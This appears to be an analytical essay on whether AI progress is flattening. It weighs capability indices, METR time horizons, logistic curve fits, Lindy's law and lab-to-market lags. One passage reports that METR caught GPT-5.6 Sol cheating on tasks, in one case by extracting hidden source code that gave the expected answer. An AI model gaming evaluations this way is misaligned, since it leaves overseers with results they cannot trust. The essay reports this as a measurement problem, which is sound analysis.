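Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. ProPakistani reported a new record of 161 for Claude Fable 5. Lee gives scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

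| Released | Model | ECI | Points per year since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | – |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150 | 18 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 161 | 13 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 21 |

The last rate covers less than three months, so an error of one point would change it by four points a year. Over the 13 months from GPT-5 to Astra, the index rose about 15 points a year, about a sixth slower than before GPT-5. That difference depends heavily on the models chosen as endpoints.

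Individual models add much too little progress to count as separate S-curves. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top position changed 17 times after February 2024 and that the median leader held it for about seven weeks. At these rates, seven weeks of progress is about two points.

Releases continued after Astra. In November 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all introduced new flagship models within ten days, and Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead with a score of 65 on a different index, from the firm Artificial Analysis, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

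### The slowdown that forecasters expected

Epoch AI and Ord both predicted in 2025 that the fastest gains from reinforcement learning would soon end. In May, Epoch AI noted that OpenAI had used ten times as much reasoning training for o3 as for o1, released four months earlier. At that pace, reasoning training would use as much computation as the largest training runs within about a year. Its growth would then have to slow to that of training computation as a whole, and progress might slow with it. In November, Ord expected "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling" after perhaps one or two more jumps, from a further 10 or 100 times more reinforcement learning.

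In July 2025 xAI showed a chart suggesting that reinforcement learning had caught up with pre-training in its Grok 4 model, using about as much computation. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close behind.

Tenfold growth every four months is a thousandfold a year, or three factors of ten, while fourfold growth a year is only 0.6 of a factor of ten. If each factor of ten brings the same gain, the yearly gain from extra reinforcement learning should have fallen to a fifth of its earlier level, but the ECI's growth slowed by a sixth at most. Progress in mathematics was very fast. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on these problems as recently as early 2026. By June, Fable 5 scored 88% on a revised version of the test, and in September OpenAI reported 98% for Astra.

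So something else kept progress going. The leading laboratories may still have had some gains left from reinforcement learning that took little compute, as Ord had allowed. They may also have improved their base models, practice problems or algorithms. Epoch AI had said that better data and algorithms could make its forecast wrong.

Ord expected most further gains to come from longer and therefore more expensive answers. Some gains probably did come from longer answers, since Epoch AI tested Fable 5 at its maximum reasoning effort. But Astra beat its predecessor on OSWorld in about half the time per task, and TecAdmin reports that Anthropic charged 20% less per token for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that every advance will multiply the cost of using the model.

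None of this refutes Ord's estimate that reinforcement learning scales poorly, because companies rarely publish how much of it they use. But even if the estimate is correct, it covers only one limit and could still give a poor forecast, as happened with optical lithography.

### A chain of techniques, or one growing input?

In April 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described the company as riding "multiple compounding S curves in pre-training, inference time, and systems design" that were doubling performance every six months, according to Laptop Mag's *Microsoft CEO brags, AI model performance is "doubling every 6 months"* (2025). ("Inference time" means the computation a model uses when answering.) Computer Weekly's *Microsoft Ignite* reported that he had given the same rate in November 2024 and contrasted it with an earlier doubling every 18 months. He didn't specify a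 measure of performance in either statement, so nobody can check the figure.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues in *The Exponential Compute Ramp* (2026) that everything else in AI follows from growth in training computation. He writes that the computation used to train the largest models grew a trillion-fold, from 10¹⁴ FLOP around 2010 to more than 10²⁶ in 2025. That is an average of about sixfold a year. He expects another thousandfold increase in "effective compute" by the end of 2028. He runs a business that sells computing power, so he has an obvious interest in the conclusion.

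Growth in computing power doesn't seem to explain all of AI's progress. The jump from GPT-4o to o1 in 2024 didn't come from a much larger training run, and Bengio and colleagues say that the improvements of 2025 also came largely without larger runs. Suleyman's forecast of a thousandfold increase in effective compute also depends on better algorithms, which effective compute includes. He cites research that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months. From April 2026 to the end of 2028, fourfold annual growth in computation gives a factor of about 44, and better algorithms at the rate he cites give another factor of 17. Multiplied together, these give an increase of about 750 times, close to his forecast.

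But techniques alone can't explain the steady pace. In OpenAI's charts for o1, the score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of computation, so progress over time stays steady only while computation grows exponentially. If computation doubled each year instead of quadrupling, the same technique would deliver half as much progress per year, because the logarithm of 2 is half the logarithm of 4.

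Computing power is the product of several technologies. Suleyman lists faster chips, faster memory, faster connections between chips, and arithmetic with fewer digits. Some of these have obvious limits. For example, developers once stored each number in 32 bits and can now often use 4. That is three halvings, and only two more are possible before reaching a single bit.

Higher spending accounts for the biggest part of the growth in training computation. By Suleyman's figures, the speed of Nvidia's main chips rose from 312 trillion operations per second in 2020 to 2,250 trillion in 2024, or about 1.6-fold a year. Fourfold annual growth in training computation therefore requires another factor of about 2.4 a year from more chips, longer runs or better use of the chips. At the price Epoch AI gives for DeepSeek-V3, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $200 million. If the whole factor of 2.4 comes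 from spending, one run would cost the same developer $16 billion after five years and $1.3 trillion after ten. The growth of computing power will have to slow well before then, unless chips improve much faster.

AI progress so far is best described as a few techniques that each turn computation into capability, with spending growing fast enough to hide their diminishing returns. A new technique can increase the capability gained from a given amount of computation, as reasoning did. If spending stopped growing, the S-curves of all existing techniques would flatten together, even though they started at different times.

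### Is the present line ending?

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) publishes an expert panel's assessment every five years. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, summarizes the third report, published on 10 November 2026. The panel argues that scaling drove the main advances since 2021, but that developers are now short of new high-quality data and computation for the largest models costs too much. It expects the next phase to rely on better algorithms, smaller models and more time for models to reason.

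This is more a forecast of succession than of stagnation. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the panel's takeaways, including that it expects the next five years to be as surprising as the last five if the current pace continues. The shift to reasoning that the panel describes was already two years old, so describing it counts only weakly as a prediction.

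The panel's warning about money is more serious for the S-curve model. The panel found that "AI is not yet paying its way", with no visible effect on macroeconomic data or company returns. Constantin adds that in the week before the report, US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. AI developers could run out of funding while their techniques still work, as the builders of faster aircraft and larger accelerators did.

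Other critics think the techniques themselves are inadequate. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long argued that systems trained mainly on text can't reach human-level intelligence, and he works on models that learn to predict how the physical world changes. The psychologist Gary Marcus has argued since at least 2022 that deep learning is hitting a wall and that developers need to combine it with explicit symbolic reasoning. The mathematics results of 2026 are hard to reconcile with a general limit on deep learning, although the training behind them goes well beyond the simple scaling that Marcus criticized. They provide very little evidence about LeCun's claim, which concerns abilities that mathematics tests don't measure.

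Bengio and colleagues, by contrast, think AI is more likely to keep improving than to plateau. Reasoning models achieved large gains through a change in technique, which they take as a sign that more clever techniques probably remain undiscovered. This success does show that larger training runs aren't the only route to progress, but one example is weak evidence about how soon the next technique will arrive or how much it will add.

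The most discussed candidate is continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from its work after release. Today's models learn mainly during training. Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, has a knowledge cutoff of June 2026. While working, it can read up to a million tokens of notes and documents at once, which lets it use what happened earlier in a task but doesn't change its parameters. An employee who makes a mistake in the first week can avoid it for years, but a model needs a written reminder or more training.

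Continual learning would ease the shortage of training data, since every job the model did would supply more. But neural networks tend to lose earlier skills when they train on new material, which is a long-standing problem. A company would also have to check a model that changes every day and keep one customer's secrets from reaching another through it. Better notes and longer memory might deliver much of the same benefit without solving these problems, just as better lenses kept optical lithography ahead of X-ray lithography.

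## Can the data show whether AI progress is flattening?

The published data can't yet show whether AI progress is flattening, because an S-curve's ceiling has almost no effect on measurements taken before the inflection point. In February 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued that METR's time horizons already showed flattening. Eleven days later, METR published a measurement far above the simpler of the researchers' two forecasts. Most evidence since then points to continued or faster growth, but the measurements have become less reliable.

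### Why early data don't contain the ceiling

Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic and fitted logistic curves to the case count at successive stages. Until the real inflection point, the fits kept placing the inflection close to the date of the forecast. Early fits also tended to put the ceiling at about twice the case count at the time. In another simulation, two outbreaks with different immunity and incubation periods produced the same case counts for 18 days and then diverged sharply, so no analysis of the first 18 days' counts could have told them apart.

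Real forecasts have failed in the same way. Sandberg and colleagues cite a peer-reviewed study from July 2020 that predicted 14.12 million COVID-19 infections in total. By September 2021 the count was at least ten times higher.

The same thing can happen with time horizons. Suppose the horizon starts at one hour and at first doubles every four months. The table compares a ceiling of 50 hours with one of 5,000.

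| Months | Ceiling 50 hours | Ceiling 5,000 hours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 1.1 |
| 16 | 12.3 | 16.0 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 19.8 | 31.8 | 1.6 |
| 24 | 28.3 | 63.2 | 2.2 |
| 36 | 45.6 | 465 | 10 |

The lower curve reaches its midpoint after about 22 months, which is also when the two curves first differ by a factor of two. These times match because any logistic curve, at its midpoint, has reached half the level that its early exponential growth would have produced. If a measurement can be wrong by a factor of two, it can't reveal the bend until roughly the midpoint, and METR's errors are often about that large. Measuring several models helps only to a degree, because they all attempt the same tasks and so share some of the error.

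### METR's time horizons

METR gives each model a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how its success rate falls as tasks get longer:

p = s(β(ln h − ln t))

Here p is the chance of success, s is the logistic function, t is the time a skilled human needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This S-curve describes one model's results across many tasks, so its shape is not evidence for or against a ceiling on progress over time.

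In its first paper, in March 2025, METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, it enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and moved to new testing software (METR, 2026). The long-run doubling time stayed the same, but recent growth looked faster.

| Period | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
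| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(METR did not retest the models from before 2023, so the first row uses their old values in both columns.)

Doubling every 109 days means growing tenfold in a year, or 17-fold if the doubling time is 89 days. METR attributes most of the revision to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, making the line between them steeper.

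| Model | Released | Original suite, minutes | Enlarged suite, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 173 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | 719 |

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The last value includes this correction but the January values above it don't, so they may be slightly high.

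### How precise are these numbers?

In a note on the correction, METR (2026) examined how much the results depend on other choices. Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes if METR counts only the tasks it has kept private. Almost all of the gap comes from a few public tasks on machine-learning research. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on those tasks.

A model's estimated horizon can fall when its results improve. METR edited the data to raise Opus 4.6's success rate to 100% on tasks shorter than 15 minutes, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. This happened because occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which makes it cross 50% at a longer task length.

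Task lengths are also uncertain. People had completed only five of the 31 tasks that should take a human eight hours or more under timed conditions, and experts estimated the lengths of the rest. METR found that about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. When estimates are this noisy, the longest ones are likely to be too high. METR's tentative correction for this would cut the horizons of leading models by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out a cut of anywhere from 0% to 60%.

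Even the enlarged task suite was nearly saturated by February 2026, according to a METR progress report (2026). In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which has a time horizon of at least 16 hours according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. If the chart flattened near 16 hours, the cause might be a shortage of hard tasks rather than a limit of the models.

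Cheating is another problem. In June, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon depended heavily on how the analysis treated cheating. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

### The Pennsylvania fits

Ge and colleagues used METR's original data but kept only the 15 models that led the field when they came out, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. They fitted a single S-curve to the models' horizons and estimated its inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. METR had placed the inflection far in the future and dismissed logistic fits, partly because small changes in the early data give very different ceilings.

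Their other model is the two-part one given earlier, in which reasoning multiplies the capability of a base model. They estimated that the base curve passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and that the reasoning curve would pass its own on 6 June 2026. At most seven of the 15 AI models were reasoning models, and all of them came out before the second date, so that date had to be estimated from the part of the curve that contains the least information about it.

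They compared the fits by mean squared error:

| Curve | Mean squared error | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 |
| Two-part model with S-curves | 204 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 |
| Two-part model with flexible splines | 512 | 23 |
| Two-part model with exponentials | 2,875 | 54 |

The paper doesn't state the units, but the errors must be in squared minutes, since no horizon in its data reached three hours. The last column therefore gives a typical error in minutes.

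Ge and colleagues' comparison favors the single S-curve, which wins easily. They chose the curve to minimize squared error in minutes and then judged it on that same quantity, while METR had fitted its exponential to the logarithms. They acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, that their two-part model has more adjustable numbers, and that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it. They also call continued exponential growth plausible and say that they aimed to show how fragile the forecasts are. They phrased the preprint's title as a question about whether AI capabilities are increasing exponentially, but gave the version for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, the bolder title *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

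### Minutes or logarithms?

If a curve underestimates every model's horizon by 10%, the error is about half a minute for GPT-4, whose horizon is 5.4 minutes, and 17 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Squared, these errors are about 0.3 and 300, so the newer model counts about a thousand times as much. If all 15 predictions were wrong by the same percentage, the four newest models would account for at least two-thirds of the total squared error, whereas all 15 would count equally if the errors were measured on a logarithmic scale.

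Fitting the logarithm of the horizon is better than fitting the horizon in minutes, because METR's measurement errors grow with the horizon. On the original suite, GPT-4's confidence interval ran from 2.5 to 10.3 minutes and GPT-5's from 68 to 281, so both extend about a factor of two in each direction. Fitting in minutes would make sense if METR measured every horizon to within the same number of minutes.

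With so much weight on four models, a short lull can look like a turning point. From o3 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the horizon rose from 94 to 173 minutes in seven months, a doubling time of about eight months. Claude Opus 4.5, released the same month as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, scored 289 minutes on the same suite. Ending the comparison at Opus 4.5 instead gives a doubling time of four and a half months. METR had published that result on 19 December 2025, but Opus 4.5 is not among the 15 models.

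### What the next models did

A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the midpoint. The models on either side of the single S-curve's midpoint, 6 June 2025, scored 94 and 109 minutes, so the curve should level off at a little over 200 minutes, or about three and a half hours. Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours. Even its lower estimate of 7 hours 11 minutes, divided by 1.55 (the largest increase METR found for any model when it changed suites), is 4.6 hours, which is still above that ceiling, so the single S-curve was wrong.

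The two-part model is harder to test because its projection stays close to METR's seven-month exponential until about 3 July 2026, then levels off. Starting from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, that exponential reaches about four hours in February 2026, a third of Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon. Both forecasts were therefore too low, and we can't use models from the first half of the year to tell which was better.

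The later plateau can still be checked. The two-part model predicts a horizon of about six hours by June 2026, with reasoning halfway to its ceiling and the base model close to its ceiling. A crude calculation from this suggests a plateau of roughly ten to fourteen hours. Mythos Preview was probably already above that, but METR considers measurements at its level unreliable.

Evidence from the autumn counts more strongly against a plateau. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next round of results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tests include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

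METR also spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast by October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast possible. METR saw no major obstacle to progress over the following 12 months, but had little confidence in that judgement. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the published version, so outside readers have to rely on METR's judgement more than they should.

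OpenAI reports a smaller change. Its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) from the Russian technology site iXBT. Epoch AI estimates a rise of 14 points a year since late 2024.

Ge and colleagues could reply that their forecast of a plateau applied only if there was no major breakthrough. That condition is reasonable, but they didn't define a breakthrough, so their forecast has the same weakness as a chain of S-curves with no rule for what counts as a new technology.

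### Alexander's reply and Lindy's law

Scott Alexander's May 2026 blog post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* responds to the paper. He agrees that every exponential must end, but objects to the assumption that it ends when somebody analyses it. He compares the paper to United Nations forecasts that falling birth rates were about to level off, and to years of forecasts that solar installations would stop accelerating. These forecasts show the same bias as Sandberg and colleagues' simulations. But he chose them because they failed, and forecasts that extended the trend in processor clock speed also failed badly. He also treats the paper as one forecast, although the early results refute only its single S-curve.

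Alexander thinks forecasters should model what drives a trend if they can. If they know nothing about it, he recommends Lindy's law, which holds that a process will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He dates the current era of AI from 2019, which made it seven years old, and puts the chance that the trend ends within two years at 22%.

This number assumes that today is equally likely to fall anywhere in the trend's total life. A trend that is *a* years old lasts at least another *s* years only if today falls within the first *a*/(*a* + *s*) of its life, which has probability *a*/(*a* + *s*). With *a* = 7 and *s* = 2, this is 7/9, so the chance of the trend ending within two years is 2/9, or 22%.

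The probability falls to one half when s = 7, so the median is seven years. The mean is infinite, because the probability falls so slowly that very long lifetimes dominate the average. Alexander's statement that the trend should continue for seven years "on average" therefore holds only for the median.

The answer depends heavily on when the trend began:

| Starting point | Age in May 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
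|---|---|---|
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 11% |
| Alexander's scaling era, 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| First reasoning model, September 2024 | 1.7 years | 54% |

Alexander says the clock should start when the trend last changed shape. Epoch AI's study found that progress sped up on several measures when reasoning models arrived, which supports the last row. But the rule predicts only that the trend will change, and the change could be another acceleration.

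The choice of quantity matters even more. Sandberg and colleagues point out that someone who knows nothing about a curve's ceiling might apply the same reasoning to its level, and their best guess would then be a ceiling at twice the current level. A horizon that doubles every seven months would reach that ceiling in seven months. Applied to time, the rule gives a median of seven more years of growth, in which the horizon would grow about 4,000-fold. Complete ignorance can't justify both predictions, so applying the rule to time already assumes something about how the trend works.

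### Does the rule suit technologies?

If every technology had the same chance of stalling each year, a technology's age would not help us predict how much longer it will grow. Lindy's law works when technologies differ greatly in how long they can grow and we can't tell which ones will last longer, because the old ones are then more likely to be durable. It fails for a technology approaching a fixed limit, since each year of growth brings the limit closer.

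When Holton published his accelerator chart in 1962, the trend was about 30 years old, so the rule's median end date was 1992. Growth in equivalent energy slowed after 1987. Clock speed had grown exponentially for 20 years by 2001, which gives a median of 2021, but the trend ended within about three years. Two hand-picked cases can't show whether the rule's probabilities are right, but the clock-speed case shows that the rule leaves out relevant evidence, since engineers in 2001 could measure how hot their chips were getting.

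Forecasters have similar information about AI, such as how fast the cost of training runs is rising. Lindy's law does not use this information, so it is a poor substitute for a model of costs, data and algorithms, though it is a useful check on anyone who is sure that the trend has ended.

### Would a successor start where the old line stops?

Many critics think language models will stall and that human-level AI needs a different approach. In a follow-up, *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander replies that needing one wouldn't necessarily delay human-level AI much. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was nine years old when he wrote. Lindy's law therefore gives a 25% chance (1 − 9/12) of an equally important invention within the next three years.

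He also argues that laboratories would spend only a few months trying out ideas they already have. Progress would then most likely resume where language models stopped, at the same rate, because developers would already have the computing power to scale up whatever worked.

Colliders are a good precedent because they continued the old trend in equivalent energy for three decades, but other cases are less encouraging. Parallel DNA sequencing brought a huge gain, but costs later fell more slowly than they had before it. X-ray lithography was also an idea that laboratories already had, but it never became the dominant method.

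Even a short gap would set the field back permanently if all later progress had to wait for the new approach, as with the late curve in the tenfold chain. The new approach also wouldn't restore the old rate if a shortage of money caused the stall. Alexander's scenario is plausible, but the mathematics of S-curves doesn't make it the default.

### A scale that may bend

Even a perfectly measured time horizon might not rise in proportion to ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on all 228 tasks. METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated this relationship from the data, and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take about 30.

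Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their statistical models also predicted success on held-out tasks better than a baseline from METR's own research on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement in prediction came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

Nguyen and Fithian say they don't dispute the exponential growth. They estimated each model's ability without converting it to human time, and found that these scores, once rescaled, match METR's line almost perfectly. So METR's chart may be a better record of ability than of time horizons in the strict sense.

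The difficulty of longer tasks matters more to the debate about flattening. Suppose ability rises steadily and the horizon doubles every four months up to 30 hours. If each further doubling of task length adds twice as much difficulty as before, the horizon will start doubling every eight months. On METR's chart this would look like the start of a plateau, even though the models were still improving at the same rate. If each further doubling added less difficulty than before, progress would appear to accelerate on the chart, again with no change in how fast the models were improving.

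### A slowdown after 2035?

Jin and colleagues forecast a much later slowdown. Using a sum of S-curves, they divide the history of AI into three waves and put the midpoint of the present one in 2024. They expect this wave to fade between 2035 and 2040 unless researchers make a fundamental theoretical breakthrough. The year 2040 is two standard deviations after the midpoint, when a logistic curve has completed about 97% of its rise. In their model, growth in the number of notable AI systems peaks in 2024 and then slows.

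Both of the biases that Sandberg and colleagues describe may affect this fit. The data end in 2023, and the fitted midpoint is only a year later. The fitted total levels off at about 2.3 times its 2023 level, close to the factor of two that early fits tend to produce whatever the real ceiling is.

The model's good fit is also weak evidence about the future. On the Akaike criterion, the model scored 168.55 for the full count of systems, practically tied with the 168.88 of a rival formula called the log-periodic power law. Economists use that formula to describe financial bubbles, and in its usual form growth speeds up towards a critical date. Two curves can therefore fit the past equally well even though one levels off and the other accelerates. The forecast is also about activity in the field, not what AI can do.

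### What would settle it?

The most direct test is to keep one set of tasks, with enough long ones, and watch the doubling time. After the midpoint of an S-curve, performance can at most double once more. Exponential growth soon exceeds that:

| Forecast | Growth after 12 months | Growth after 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| S-curve already past its midpoint | Less than 2 times | Less than 2 times |
| Doubling every seven months | 3.3 times | 5.9 times |
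| Doubling every four months | 8 times | 23 times |

If measurements have errors of a factor of two, a year of good data should be enough to distinguish a plateau from doubling every four months. Distinguishing it from doubling every seven months would probably take 18 months or more. Researchers should also check whether ability, estimated without using human task times, slows when the time horizon does. If only the time horizon slows, the human-time scale is the more likely cause.

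To distinguish a chain of S-curves from steady acceleration, we need to know whether the trend line for progress jumps or changes slope. A new technique that adds a one-off gain raises the line without changing its slope. If AI is speeding up its own development, the line should keep getting steeper. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no change in slope, and that only its unreleased models rule this out. Outsiders can't check this unless laboratories publish results for unreleased models.

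Progress on work that programs can't easily grade should be charted separately. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's records of its own research tasks show much slower growth than METR's chart would suggest. Progress on automatically graded tasks and on tasks that need judgement could follow different curves, with one still rising steeply after the other has flattened.

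Any slowdown in AI progress has to be compared with the growth of computing power. If the rate of progress halves while training computation keeps quadrupling each year, current techniques are probably nearing their limits. If both slow together, the techniques may still have room to improve, and a lack of money for more computation would be limiting progress.

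## How long does a new technique take to get from the laboratory to the market?

A new technique can take from a few months to several decades to reach the market, and much of that range comes from differences in which events are counted as the start and the end. In American industry around 1980, about seven years passed on average between an academic finding and the first product that depended on it. The best-known AI techniques of the last decade took between two and a half and five and a half years, while some recent improvements to existing models took less than a year. Ordinary firms still take years to adopt the laboratories' products.

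### What a shorter lag would change

The lab-to-market lag is the time from the first published or working demonstration of a technique to its first commercial product. If today's technology will stall in 2030 and the lag is five years, its successor must have worked in a laboratory by 2025 to be on sale by then. To keep progress from slowing, it must have worked even earlier, because a new product starts near the bottom of its S-curve and needs time to overtake the old one.

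The lag also affects how much we can learn by looking for successors. If techniques reach the market every two years and each takes seven years to get there, three or four must be on the way at any time (7/2 = 3.5). A forecaster who found none would have good reason to expect a stall. If the lag were one year, no successor would be on the way half the time even with steady progress, so finding none would be weak evidence of a stall.

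A shorter lag makes progress arrive sooner, but doesn't necessarily make it faster in the long run. Suppose laboratories discover a new technique every T years, and the lag changes by d years per year. Successive products then arrive T(1 + d) years apart. If the lag shrinks by 0.2 years every year, a two-year spacing becomes 1.6 years and growth is 25% faster. Once the lag stops shrinking, the spacing returns to two years and growth returns to its old rate. After the lag has fallen from five years to one, each new product therefore reaches the market four years earlier than it otherwise would have.

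The lag adds to the time between products if laboratories can't start on the next technique until the last one is on sale, perhaps because they need the revenue. With two years of research and a two-year lag, products arrive four years apart. Halving the lag reduces every later gap to three years.

### Thirty years for the computer mouse

In *The Long Nose of Innovation*, Buxton (2008) argues that most of the work behind a successful technology happens long before the public notices it. His main example is the computer mouse. The table follows his dates and adds the German firm Telefunken, which designed its own mouse and offered it with its computers from 1968.

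| Year | Event | Years since the first mouse |
|---|---|---|
| About 1965 | William English and Doug Engelbart build a mouse | 0 |
| 1968 | Telefunken offers a mouse for sale | 3 |
| 1980 | 3 Rivers sells the PERQ-1 workstation with a mouse | 15 |
| 1984 | Apple's Macintosh brings the mouse to public attention | 19 |
| 1995 | Windows 95 makes it ubiquitous | 30 |

Buxton believed that the PERQ-1 was the first computer on the market to use a mouse, which would make the lag from laboratory to market 15 years. But Telefunken had already sold a mouse, though to very few customers, which reduces the lag to three years. The date of a first product is therefore much less certain than it sounds, and it can be decades before most people start using the technology.

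Buxton also describes an analysis by Butler Lampson, a colleague at Microsoft, who traced technologies such as local networks and relational databases from their beginnings until each supported a billion-dollar industry. This typically took 20 years, and 30 was not unusual. Buxton concludes from this that any technology that will matter in the next ten years is already at least ten years old.

That rule is hard to test, because almost every technology builds on an older one. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, appeared only five years after the transformer, the network design it uses. It breaks the rule if we count from the transformer, but not if we count from neural networks, which date from the 1950s.

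Lampson presented his analysis in 2003 to a board of the US National Research Council. The board has published a series of charts, known as "tire tracks", that trace how computing research moved into industry. The chart in the council's *Continuing Innovation in Information Technology* (2012) has separate lines for university research, company research, the period after the first significant products, and industries with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. Hill, a computer scientist who wrote about the chart, notes that annual revenue from personal computers passed $1 billion in the mid-1980s and $10 billion in the early 2000s.

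These charts don't give an average lag or show that it is shrinking. We can't measure a trend by comparing editions, because the committee changed what the green lines mean, from billion-dollar industries in 2012 to products and services in 2020. The National Academies' *Innovation in Information Technology* (2003) emphasized a "long, unpredictable incubation period", and their *Information Technology Innovation* (2020) found that the time from research to commercial impact varies widely. Some ideas scale up quickly when funding is available, while others take decades or revive after researchers have lost interest. For example, IBM and others worked on virtual machines, which let several users share one computer, in the 1960s. Academics reinvented the idea in the 1990s, and it became a foundation of cloud computing.

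Computing may even be fast by general standards. Gross, Hanna and colleagues found that several energy technologies took between 20 and almost 70 years to go from invention to widespread use (*How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take*, 2018).

### Seven years from academic finding to product

The economist Edwin Mansfield measured the earlier stage in *Academic research and industrial innovation* (1991), using data from 76 large American firms in seven industries. He asked research executives which of the products and processes their firms introduced between 1975 and 1985 could not have been developed without academic research, except after a substantial delay. About 11% of new products and 9% of new processes fell into this group.

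For this group, Mansfield measured the time from the academic finding to the first commercial introduction. If a product needed several findings, he started the clock at the last one. The overall average was 7.0 years, with a standard error of about 0.6 years. Industry averages ranged from 4.2 years for instruments to 9.8 for metals, and the average for information processing was also 7.0.

Larger firms took longer. Mansfield's regression gives

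lag = 5.72 + 0.38S + 5.68M

where S is the firm's annual sales in billions of 1985 dollars and M is 1 for metals firms and 0 for all others. A firm outside metals with $1 billion in sales would take 6.1 years, and one with $10 billion would take 9.5. Mansfield suggests that development is often slower in large firms, and that some small firms exist precisely to commercialize academic research. But the formula explains only 30% of the variation between firms.

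Two features of the study shorten the measured lag. Mansfield measured from the last necessary finding, which leaves out the time between earlier findings and that one. He also counted only research from the 15 years before a product's introduction, so no lag could be longer than that. If the lags within the 15-year limit were spread evenly, their average would be 7.5 years, however many longer lags had been excluded.

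An earlier study by Gellman reduces the second worry. It covered American innovations from 1953 to 1973 without a 15-year limit and found an average lag of 7.2 years for those from academic research. Mansfield warns that the two samples differ in many ways. Taken at face value, though, they show no clear change in the lag over about twenty years, but a change of less than a year would have been hard to detect because Mansfield's average alone has a standard error of 0.6 years.

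The lag may have started to fall afterwards. Mansfield's 1998 update of *Academic research and industrial innovation* repeated the survey with 77 firms for 1986 to 1994, replacing the oil industry with machinery. The share of products that depended on academic research was similar. According to a summary of the paper on AcaWiki, the lag had fallen significantly. This is the best historical evidence of a shorter lab-to-market lag, but it compares only two periods.

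### Rivals now arrive sooner

The largest historical decline is in a later stage, the time between a new product's launch and the entry of competitors. Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-mover advantage and the speed of competitive entry, 1887-1986*, measured this time for 46 major new products in the United States. The average fell from almost 33 years at the turn of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986, which is equivalent to halving about every 23 years.

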